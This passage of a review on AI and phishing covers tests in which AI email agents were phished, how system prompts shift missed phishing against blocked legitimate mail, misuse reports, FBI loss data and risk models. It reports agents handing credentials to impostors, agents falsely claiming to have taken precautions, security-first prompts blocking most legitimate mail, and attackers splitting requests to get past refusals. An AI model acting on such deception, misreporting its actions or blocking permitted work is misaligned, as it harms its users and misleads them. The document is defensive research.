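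When an AI agent handles someone's email, the agent is the actual recipient, so researchers can test it directly without asking whether it behaves like a person.

Varonis, a security company, describes one such test in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). It built an agent on OpenClaw, a platform for running AI agents, and gave it a mailbox of invented business records. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It faced four phishing attempts under two sets of instructions, one about productivity only and one that also told it to beware of phishing and verify senders.

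| Phishing attempt | Productivity instructions | With added warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed team leader asks for system credentials | Sent them | Sent them |
| Supposed colleague asks for customer data | Sent it | Sent it |
| Gift card offer with a link | Opened the page and entered made-up details before recognising the fraud | Refused |
| Malicious application asks for access to the account | Stopped before granting it | Stopped before granting it |

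The agent did well when the evidence was technical, such as a suspicious web address, but badly when it had to doubt a plausible colleague. It sent the credentials to an outside address despite instructions to verify identities first. Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at spotting technical tricks but worse at noticing that a colleague is acting out of character. However, no people took the same test, and Varonis does not report how often it repeated each attempt. With four scenarios, the test can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

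Varonis distinguishes agent phishing from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model inside a document or web page. The phishing messages in its test were ordinary requests that could also have deceived an employee. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find little in them, so the defence has to check who is making the request.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which GPT-5.4 played an attacker trying to persuade personal agents to send money or reveal sensitive information. The test had 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. In the Chinese tasks, the attacker succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6 and 84.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-6 was not tested in English, where success rates against the other models ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

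These rates come from a deliberately difficult set of tasks. In a quarter of them the agent had no way to verify the attacker's story, and in another quarter accomplices confirmed it. But no model verified more than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Some agents said they had taken a precaution, such as calling the police, when they had done nothing. Someone relying on such an agent might take no further action because they believed the problem was under control.

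Adding a safety instruction cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. The rate against GLM-5 fell only from 61.8% to 36.9%. When the attacker combined persuasion with prompt injection, GPT-5.4 failed in 45% of tasks even with the safety instruction. As in Varonis's test, no people faced the same attacks, so the results do not show whether someone would be safer reading their own mail.

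### How instructions change what gets through

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how much an agent's standing instructions matter. In the PhishNChips benchmark, 11 models decided whether to proceed with or block the links in 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all invented. Each model did this under ten sets of instructions, for a total of 220,000 decisions. The table shows averages across the models for four of the ten sets.

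| Instructions | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% with a different set of instructions. The security-first instructions also made it block about 83% of legitimate mail. In an inbox with 1,000 legitimate emails and ten phishing emails, an average model with those instructions would block 570 legitimate emails and about nine phishing emails. Most people would probably loosen the settings or turn the agent off.

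More specific instructions worked better at first. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to check whether the sender's domain matched the links in the email, it caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked 3.8% of legitimate mail. But it caught only 30.1% of phishing when attackers controlled both the sending address and the linked site, so that the two matched. It also blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked to an outside service, as a video call invitation might. The low false alarm rate depended on a benchmark in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains.

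Litvak left out slower reasoning models as impractical for sorting email, and the models in the benchmark are no longer current, so GPT-4o-mini's rates are not reliable estimates for today's agents. The more lasting result is that a safety test of a model under one set of instructions may provide little information about an agent that uses the same model under different instructions.

### What delegation changes

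Employees differ in what makes them suspicious, but copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. Suppose a phishing email goes to 10,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of falling for it. About 100 of them will, and the number will rarely be below 80 or above 120. Now suppose all 10,000 use identical agents, and each phishing email has a 1% chance of deceiving all of them. The average is still 100 victims per campaign, but about 99 campaigns in 100 deceive nobody and the remaining one deceives everyone.

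An attacker can also practise on an agent, which they cannot do in the same way with a company's accountant. Anyone who can get the same product could try messages on their own copy. At a 1% success rate, about 300 sufficiently different attempts would give a 95% chance of finding one that works. Real agents would vary somewhat, because they have different instructions and mailboxes and some randomness. Switching to another company's model may not add much variety, though, since Litvak found that all the models tested seemed to treat a match between sender and link as a sign of legitimacy.

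Shared software has one advantage for defenders, which is that once a developer discovers a weakness, an update can protect every user at once. Training 10,000 people takes months and, in the trials described earlier, achieved little. But an organisation that uses identical agents in place of staff loses the unusually alert employee who might have reported the first phishing email.

Delegation also weakens some protections that do not depend on a person's judgement. A passkey stops an attacker from logging in with a stolen password, but an agent that is already logged in can send out data itself. It can also email other employees from a trusted account.

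Varonis recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent sends credentials, makes payments or writes to a new address. It also suggests limiting which records an agent can reach when an outside email has triggered the task. Approval works only if the person has enough information to judge the request. If the agent reports that a supplier has changed its bank details and asks permission to pay, it is presenting the attacker's claim as fact.

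Summaries raise the same concern. In the 2024 experiment on university volunteers, the most common reason for suspicion was an unfamiliar address. A summary may leave out that address or any odd wording, and present the request in the style of an assistant the person uses every day. As a result, the person might trust the summary more than they would have trusted the message. A good assistant could instead lower their trust by putting a warning at the top. PhishNChips and SEA do not include people reading summaries, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

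### Asking a chatbot whether a message is a scam

A person can also keep control of their inbox and ask a chatbot about a suspicious message. Litvak describes Fraud-R1, a 2025 benchmark that tests this kind of advice over several rounds of conversation. It evaluates the advice rather than what people do with it, and according to Litvak, it does not analyse how often the chatbot gives false alarms. A chatbot that called everything a scam could therefore score better than it should.

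Accurate advice from a chatbot helps only people who ask for it. People who click out of habit will not ask first, and those who do ask are probably already suspicious. Many of them might have ignored the message without advice, so a chatbot that wrongly calls it safe can turn a cautious person into a victim.

Suppose that 200 people ask a chatbot about phishing messages they have received, and that 20 of them would have clicked without advice. If everyone follows the chatbot's answer, ten people click when it misses 5% of the messages, and 30 click when it misses 15%. Advice that everyone follows therefore reduces clicks only if the chatbot's miss rate is lower than the rate at which those people would have clicked on their own.

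Heiding and colleagues tested chatbots as filters on AI-written phishing emails that had drawn a click rate of about 55% from participants without any advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed none of the emails, but GPT-4o missed 85%, well above that click rate. Both models are now old, and the researchers did not give the verdicts to recipients. A direct test would randomly offer some recipients a chatbot and compare how many people in each group act on phishing and how many ignore legitimate mail.

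## What is known from real attacks

Researchers cannot randomly assign criminals to work with or without a language model. To find out whether the uplift seen in experiments also appears in real crime, they have to rely on records that companies and police keep for other purposes. AI companies' reports on banned accounts are the most direct source on what attackers do with models, but they contain little about how much money victims lost.

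### What scammers and phishing groups use models for

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements that sent targets to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation continued on Telegram, with replies from both workers and automated systems. A "mentor" then pressed the target for larger and larger payments, in messages that ChatGPT wrote or translated. This division of labour resembles the one that insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

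Scammers also use models for ordinary office work. One group that posed as law firms, offering to recover money lost to earlier scams, used ChatGPT most often for translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian town of Poipet whose members used models to create dating personas, forge documents and keep records of workers' debts and fines. They also made advertisements recruiting "chatters", so the operation evidently still needed people to talk to its targets.

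An app company in China automated far more of the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. The rest were paid workers, who handled video calls. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. At one message a minute, about 490 people would have to work two 40-hour weeks to send that many.

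Anthropic also disrupted a Russian espionage group that had automated most of a phishing operation. Its AI workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent the emails and monitored for successful compromises, while the human operator mainly refined the workflows. The group's phishing platform gave it access to mail from at least eight organisations. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which was breaking into organisations long before it had these tools, so some of the attacks would probably have succeeded without AI.

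Google's reports describe growing use too. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to malware that uses AI while it runs. The February 2026 edition still listed productivity gains in researching and deceiving targets. Security Affairs' *Google*, an article on those findings, mentions phishing messages without the usual language errors and long exchanges that build trust before the attacker sends malware. By May, the group described a move to "industrial-scale" use.

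### What a provider can and cannot see

An AI provider can read months of an account's requests, which may include plans, translated conversations and notes on individual victims. It usually cannot see whether a message reached anyone or whether the recipient paid. The dating network's own messages suggested that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

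Outside information can fill some of the gaps. The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that many groups use more than one company's models. Each provider may therefore see only part of an operation. The Chinese app company, for example, used Claude for its personas and other models for pictures and for suggesting replies to its workers. Providers do not see attackers' use of open models at all.

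The published cases are also selective, since Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable ones and not typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and that had enough detail to classify. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while some activities that come after a break-in grew. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya infers from this that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. However, 80% of these accounts had misused Claude Code, a programming tool, so the sample probably contains few people who only wanted an email written. Some attackers may also have switched to another company's model for phishing emails.

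Refusals in real use have the same weakness as refusal tests. Anthropic's safeguards refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building malware and phishing pages, but Anthropic found that they worked less consistently when the group split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. With the dating apps, the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

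Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but its investigators see only the attacks made with AI, so they have to estimate how those attacks would have gone without it. Providers also see people using models to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. This ratio compares uses and doesn't show how many people were protected or harmed.

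### How much malicious email AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known measurement. The researchers worked with Barracuda, an email security company, on malicious and unsolicited emails it had collected between February 2022 and April 2025. Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* reports that by the final month, 51% of spam was AI-generated, but only 14% of business email compromise messages were.

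These are estimates, because nobody can check whether a person or an AI wrote a criminal's email. Detectors of AI text rely on statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is, or learn from examples of human and AI writing. Hao and colleagues could compare later emails with those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote the older emails, so the share that a detector flags is its false alarm rate. It is harder to establish what share of AI-written emails a detector catches. Researchers can generate test emails themselves, but attackers may use other models or edit the results.

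With both rates, the true share of AI-written email is

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The table applies this to a detector that flags 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, using invented error rates.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True share of spam | True share of business email compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 53% | 14% |
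| 5% | 95% | 51% | 10% |
| 1% | 70% | 72% | 19% |

False alarms matter most when AI-written email is uncommon. They could also become more frequent, for example if more fraudsters use grammar checkers or translation software that makes their own writing look like a model's.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would measure only how many attackers had adopted AI. If half of all spammers switch to a language model and the same number of people fall for their messages, the AI share rises to 50% and losses stay the same. The study also includes only emails that Barracuda's filter caught. If AI helped some messages get past the filter, the data would omit those messages and any victims they had.

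Wei Hao told TechRepublic, for *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers were using AI mainly to evade filters and remove errors. The emails had not become more urgent. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to be testing different wordings to see which get through and attract more clicks. This testing could make attacks more successful even if the AI's first draft is no better than a person's, but Barracuda gives no figures for the effect.

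### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, compared with nearly $4.9 billion the year before. Phishing and spoofing complaints fell by 1% from 193,407, but losses from them rose from about $70 million to $216 million.

The picture over two years differs greatly between types of crime.

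| Crime type | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | $19 million | $216 million | More than 11-fold |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 72,984 | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 17,823 | 23,159 | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | +42% |
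| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |

Phishing losses have risen sharply, but a small number of cases accounts for much of the total. In 2025, fewer than 4% of phishing complaints involved cryptocurrency, but those complaints made up just over half of the losses.

### What the AI label counts

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, so there is no trend yet. It recorded 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. It listed 803 of these complaints, with losses of $10.3 million, under phishing and spoofing. The breakdown by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 complaints, so the phishing figure may be too low.

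The label depends only on whether the complaint mentions AI, so it can miss some cases and include others in which the criminal used no AI. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme would mention AI even if a person had written every message. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-labelled losses, so wrongly included complaints could greatly affect the total.

The FBI notes that investment losses labelled as involving AI came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in total investment losses, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap does not show it, because the figures could be the same if most investment scammers did not use AI.

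The average loss in AI-labelled complaints is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the type of crime. Among investment complaints, the average is about $145,000 with the AI label and $118,500 overall. People who lost more may also write longer complaints, giving them more chances to mention AI.

### Why the losses are hard to attribute

Many victims never report their losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, thinks the FBI's totals are probably only a fraction of the true cost. The trend would still be reliable if victims reported the same fraction of their losses every year. But if they reported 10% one year and 12.6% the next, reported losses would rise by 26% without any increase in crime.

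Reporting of phishing can be unstable. Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by a third. A change in who reports phishing, or in how many people give their age (which is optional), seems a more likely explanation than criminals deceiving 17 times as many older people and far fewer of everyone else.

Fraud was also growing quickly before attackers had ChatGPT. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, compared with 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were larger, at more than $4 billion each. The dollar figures therefore support blaming AI more than the percentages do, but neither measure shows what losses would have been without it.

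### Has AI raised harm or replaced other tools?

The evidence that AI has already increased harm is strongest for scams carried out through conversation. The Chinese dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks with far fewer workers than that many messages would otherwise have required. Losses to investment and romance fraud also rose sharply between 2023 and 2025. For investment fraud, the average loss per complaint hardly changed, so nearly all of the growth came from additional complaints. AI could have caused this increase by letting scammers talk to more people, but scam centres could also have trafficked more workers, or more victims could have come forward.

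The evidence that attackers have mostly swapped tools is better for email. Business email compromise depends on a believable message, yet losses rose by only 3% in two years. In the Braunschweig experiment, generic emails written by AI had no advantage, and most spam is generic. OpenAI found that groups were fitting AI into their existing ways of working instead of building new ones. It also concluded that scammers' success depends significantly on how they distribute their messages, whatever they use AI for. In the Indonesian case, targeted advertising seems to have been a main cause of engagement.

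AI can affect losses even when the total stays nearly flat. If AI had raised business email compromise losses by 10% and better payment checks had cut them by 6%, the total would have risen by about 3%.

Even if AI increased the success of real attacks as much as it does in experiments, crime figures might not show it. In Braunschweig, personalisation by AI multiplied clicks by about 1.8. If AI writes 14% of business email compromise messages, as in the Barracuda data, and makes each of them 1.8 times as likely to succeed, total losses would be about 11% higher than without AI. Reported losses from this type of fraud fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect. The comparison is rough, because a click is not a payment, but it means that the flat total is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

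Replacing a tool can also raise harm if the new one is cheaper. To measure the marginal risk, investigators would need to know what the same group earned before and after it adopted AI. Some of that information may already exist. The Indonesian dating network had ChatGPT write status reports that identified each victim and the worker handling that victim. If police matched records like these with complaints and bank transfers, they could check how much the victims lost and whether each worker was bringing in more money on average.

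## Putting user behaviour into a risk estimate

Crime records do not yet show how much AI adds to phishing losses, and they arrive too late for a company that has to decide whether to release an AI model. Some researchers therefore build risk models, which combine estimates for each part of an attack into one figure for expected harm. SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, led the most detailed attempt for cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, two of which begin with phishing. Its co-authors include Fred Heiding, who led the two experiments on volunteers.

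### Expected harm as a product

For each kind of attack, the model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The paper's worked example is ransomware. Ten criminal groups each attack 200 small or medium-sized firms a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Total losses come to about $102 million a year without AI.

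The researchers chose the steps each attack requires from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of the individual steps. Experts estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the previous one worked.

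Experts then estimate every factor again for attackers who have AI. They give a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Multiplying only the best guesses would usually underestimate the average, because the ranges tend to extend further above the best guess than below it. For example, if an attacker could make anywhere from 50 to 600 attempts and the most likely number is 200, the formula the researchers use gives an average of about 242.

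The results are very uncertain. In the ransomware example with late-2025 AI, the middle 90% of simulated totals runs from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and offer them mainly so that other experts can point to the inputs they disagree with.

The risk model makes two simplifications that matter for phishing. It assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, since determined attackers can still get around safeguards. The AI's refusals therefore don't affect the estimate. The risk model also holds defences constant while attackers improve.

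### Two scenarios that begin with phishing

| | Invoice fraud | Selling stolen access |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | One to three people with about $10,000 |
| Targets | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Firms with 50 to 250 employees |
| Phishing leads to | An inbox, where the attacker alters a real invoice | Malware that collects passwords |
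| Source of income | A payment to the wrong account | Other criminals, who buy the passwords |

The first scenario resembles the case of a man who redirected $470,000 in payments by posing as a construction company worker. In the second, most of the damage happens after the phisher sells the passwords. The researchers modelled the phisher's work in some detail but only roughly estimated how often buyers use the passwords for ransomware and how much those attacks cost.

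The baseline draws on crime statistics, past cases and security companies' reports, mostly from the previous two or three years, and an expert reviewed each model. It is meant to represent a period before criminals had widely adopted AI. That assumption is doubtful for phishing, because in Barracuda's data AI was writing about half of all spam by April 2025. If the baseline already includes AI-written phishing, the model will underestimate the uplift from AI.

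Of the nine scenarios, invoice fraud had the largest estimated increase in harm from the AI of late 2025. The reasons given were that AI can write personalised emails and can gather and process information about targets. Invoice fraud was also one of the two scenarios with the largest increase in the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues show the size of the increase as a bar on a chart, with a wide range around it, but give no figure in the text.

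Expected harm also rose in the stolen-access scenario, although part of the estimate fell. The researchers partly attribute such falls to the expectation that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attacker. They also found that the estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. A fall can therefore result from the method rather than from AI.

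Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the phishing uplift, as it did for every scenario except one on ransomware, which nine human cybersecurity experts worked on. The model played five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender, but none of the five specialises in fraud victims or employee behaviour. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

For the scenario that both Claude and the human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The invoice-fraud result depends heavily on the number of attacks, the kind of estimate on which Claude and the experts disagreed most.

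Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numerical predictions are easier to check than words like "significantly". If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses barely change, someone should review the model. Reported losses from business email compromise, which includes invoice fraud, rose by only 3% in two years. This is a reason to ask for the SaferAI estimate's inputs before relying on the ranking. It does not refute the estimate, which covers only amateurs attacking smaller targets and assumes that all of them make full use of AI.

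### Predicting persuasion from hacking tests

To link the estimates to a model's abilities, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles on subjects such as cryptography and web security. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities that an AI has to find, exploit or fix. The estimates for every factor in all nine scenarios depend on one of these two benchmarks.

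Neither benchmark involves a person who might be deceived. Murray and colleagues list the lack of benchmarks for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access) as a limitation. They wanted tests with fixed scores, so they avoided any that a language model grades. They considered Meta's CyberSecEval, which includes the phishing test on a simulated victim, but this rule counted against it.

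The problem also came up in the ransomware scenario, where someone has to negotiate the ransom. The researchers linked this step to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files. Several human experts found it hard to infer negotiating ability from performance on the puzzles. They noted that coding and negotiating used to improve together because both came from training on large amounts of text, but that newer training can greatly improve a model's technical skills while barely improving its writing.

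Estimates of phishing risk based on the benchmarks could therefore be too high or too low. GPT-4 was weak at hacking by current standards, but its emails drew about as many clicks from university employees as those written by a professional. A later model could solve every puzzle without writing a more convincing email. But the planning and tool use that help with hacking might also help a model research its targets, which was the main weakness of the system in Braunschweig.

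Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as proxies, but say that controlled studies of attacks with and without AI would ideally replace them. They chose benchmarks partly because such studies are expensive and can only test existing systems. These reasons apply more strongly to attacks on power grids than to phishing, where researchers have already compared click rates among thousands of people. A phishing model could start from those results and use benchmarks only to adjust for newer systems.

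### A network that ends with an opened email

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose representing AI-enabled phishing as a Bayesian network, a more flexible way to combine evidence. In this type of diagram, each node is a variable with several possible states, and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a table of conditional probabilities, which give the chance of each of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that point to it. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack.

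In an invented example, a click depends on two nodes: whether the message is generic or personalised, and whether the recipient is wary.

| Chance of a click | Wary recipient | Unwary recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 3% | 9% |
| Personalised message | 6% | 14% |

If half of recipients are wary, 6% click on generic messages and 10% on personalised ones. The network can also be used to infer wariness from clicks. Someone who has clicked on a personalised message has a 70% chance of having been unwary. If news of AI scams makes three-quarters of recipients wary, the click rate for personalised messages falls to 8%, which reverses half of the original increase from 6% to 10%.

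Jackson and colleagues sketch a network that includes nodes for the AI's command of language and for technical email filtering. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email, but most of what determines the loss happens after that. In the invented campaign at the building-supplies wholesaler, 120 employees opened the message and the firm lost one payment. To estimate losses, the network would need further nodes for clicking, entering a password, getting past the second login check and moving money.

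Jackson and colleagues list studies of how susceptible employees are, and of how well retraining works, among the evidence that could set the probabilities in their proposed network. They also cite the 54% and 12% click rates from the university volunteers, describing the 12% as the rate for "traditional attacks". If a modeller entered those figures directly, the network's estimate for all phishing without AI would be based on one toned-down spam email.

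Jackson and colleagues offer the network as an illustration and acknowledge its limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell products. There is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, and no objective data on intolerable risk to check the finished model against. Someone also has to keep revising the structure as attacks change. Even with a good estimate, they think society would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

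### From clicks to compromised accounts

The steps after the click deserve as much attention as the email, as a small calculation shows. Suppose attackers deliver 10,000 messages. In the Braunschweig experiment, 3.7% of generic AI-written emails led to a click, compared with about 10% of personalised ones. Assume that 30% of those who click enter a password and that 10% of their accounts have no effective second check. The attackers then get into about 11 accounts with generic messages and 30 with personalised ones.

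The fairer comparison from the same experiment includes only employees who had public information online, and the rates are 5.9% and 10.4%. The table uses these rates in every row except the first.

| Assumptions | Accounts, generic | Accounts, personalised | Extra accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% and 10% click | 11.1 | 30.0 | 18.9 |
| 5.9% and 10.4% click | 17.7 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| The same, but only 1% of accounts lack a second check | 1.77 | 3.12 | 1.35 |
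| 10% lack a second check, and ten times as many messages | 177 | 312 | 135 |

The inputs are multiplied, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and their relative importance depends on how far each could realistically change. Correcting the comparison group reduces the extra accounts by less than a third, while better login protection reduces them by 90%. A tenfold increase in volume increases them tenfold. Over these ranges, volume and login protection affect the estimate most, and the click rate, which researchers have studied most, affects it least.

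The later steps are also more uncertain than the click rate. If between 20% and 50% of people who click enter a password, and between 1% and 10% of accounts are unprotected, 1,040 clicks on personalised messages could lead to anywhere from 2 to 52 compromised accounts. Another large experiment on click rates would do little to narrow that range.

The last row increases volume equally for both attackers, so it does not show uplift from volume. If AI lets an attacker move from 10,000 generic messages to 100,000 personalised ones, compromised accounts rise nearly 18-fold, from 17.7 to 312. Murray and colleagues attribute such an increase to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its growth, which here assigns about 80% to volume and 20% to the higher click rate.

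How much volume AI adds depends on what the attacker did before. Attackers could already easily send generic messages in enormous numbers, so AI may add little there. The gain should be much larger for an attacker who used to personalise messages by hand. At the human writer's 24.2% click rate in Braunschweig, 1,000 messages personalised by hand would compromise about seven accounts, compared with 31 for 10,000 automated ones.

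### When one step changes another

The calculation assumes that each percentage stays the same when something else changes. People can break that assumption at every step.

Recipients may become warier as they see more phishing, and their reports help the IT department block later messages. If ten times the volume halves the click rate, attackers get five times as many accounts instead of ten. A Bayesian network can include this effect with an arrow from volume to wariness. But its arrows cannot form a loop, so if wariness leads attackers to send fewer messages, the modeller needs separate nodes for this month and the next.

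People who click only because a message is personalised may also be less likely to enter a password than those who would have clicked anyway, since they were careful enough to ignore the generic version. In the example, personalisation adds 450 clicks to the original 590. If only 10% of the additional people enter a password, instead of 30%, the attackers get into about 22 accounts instead of 31. Personalisation then increases clicks by three-quarters but compromised accounts by only a quarter.

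The effect could also go the other way. Someone who believes an email about their own project may be less likely to question the page it links to. If 45% of the people who click on a personalised message enter a password, the attackers get into about 47 accounts. The click rates from Braunschweig are compatible with either result.

Averages can also hide a connection between how users behave and how well their accounts are protected. Suppose that 10% of accounts lack a second check, and that their owners are twice as likely as everyone else to give away a password. Those owners would then make up 18% of the people who do so, and personalised messages would compromise 57 accounts instead of 31, even though every average in the calculation would still be correct.

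SaferAI's formula allows for some of this because experts estimate each step given that the previous one succeeded, both with and without AI. An expert could estimate that people are less likely to enter a password after clicking on an AI-written email than after clicking on one written without AI, but would need evidence for that estimate. The model also records each step only as a success or a failure, so it does not distinguish someone who clicked confidently from someone who clicked and immediately had doubts.

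Attackers can respond to protection by switching targets. If one firm cuts its unprotected accounts from 10% to 1%, its expected losses from this attack fall by 90%. But if the attackers then send the same 10,000 messages to a similar firm where 10% of accounts are still unprotected, they compromise as many accounts as before. The first firm's estimate therefore doesn't hold for society as a whole. Attackers might instead switch to invoice fraud by email, which does not always require a stolen password.

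SaferAI examined whether AI would let criminals attack larger and better-defended victims. In its ransomware models, AI led more attackers to target small firms, but few more to target large ones. The researchers say this question needs more direct modelling.

### Why a scammer might prefer an implausible message

An attacker's choice of message also depends on how much work the replies will take. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why some fraudsters kept using a story that most people already recognised as a scam. Sending emails cost almost nothing, but each reply required work, so a scammer could lose money if many replies came from people who would never pay. An absurd story discouraged most of those people from replying, leaving mainly those who were more likely to pay.

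Herley treated this as the same kind of problem that a recipient faces with email. The scammer has to separate two overlapping groups, and will make mistakes. If N people receive the message, expected profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

Here d is the share of people who would eventually pay, t is the share of them who reply, and G is the profit from each. A share f of everyone else also replies, and each of those replies costs the scammer C in wasted work. When d is very small, even a low f can wipe out the profit.

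Suppose a million people receive a message, and 100 of them would each bring in $2,000. A plausible story gets replies from 80 of those 100 and about 10,000 others. An implausible story gets replies from 40 of them and only 500 others.

| Cost of each wasted conversation | Profit, plausible story | Profit, implausible story |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$40,000 | $70,000 |
| $1 | $150,000 | $79,500 |

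If each wasted conversation costs $20, the scammer makes more money with the implausible story. The plausible story becomes more profitable when the cost falls below about $8.40. If a language model lowers the cost to $1, the scammer does better to switch to the plausible story, and the number of victims doubles from 40 to 80, even though the model is no more persuasive than the worker it replaced. The share of conversations that end in a payment falls from 7.4% to 0.8%.

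Good writing can become more valuable to a scammer when each reply costs less. While replies are expensive, a scammer may not want a more believable opening message. With cheaper replies, it would become worth pursuing people who find the old story ridiculous but might believe a better one. A risk model that estimates the effects of better writing and cheaper labour separately, and then multiplies them, can miss this interaction.

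Herley's argument is mathematical and does not prove that scammers chose their stories for this reason. It also applies mainly to frauds that require work after the victim replies. In password phishing, an extra visitor to a fake login page creates almost no extra work for the attacker, so a more convincing message is nearly always better unless it also leads to more reports.

### Fraud and manipulation in company thresholds

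Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities or outcomes that would require stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026. Developers revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ.

| Company | What the cyber threshold concerns | Does it name fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Breaking into well-protected networks, finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, large-scale scams | Yes |
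| OpenAI | Automated attacks on well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting software flaws | No |
| Anthropic | Sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks | No |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe harm | No |
| Microsoft | Help for less skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks, including on infrastructure | No |
| Amazon | Help for moderately skilled attackers in finding and exploiting valuable flaws | No |

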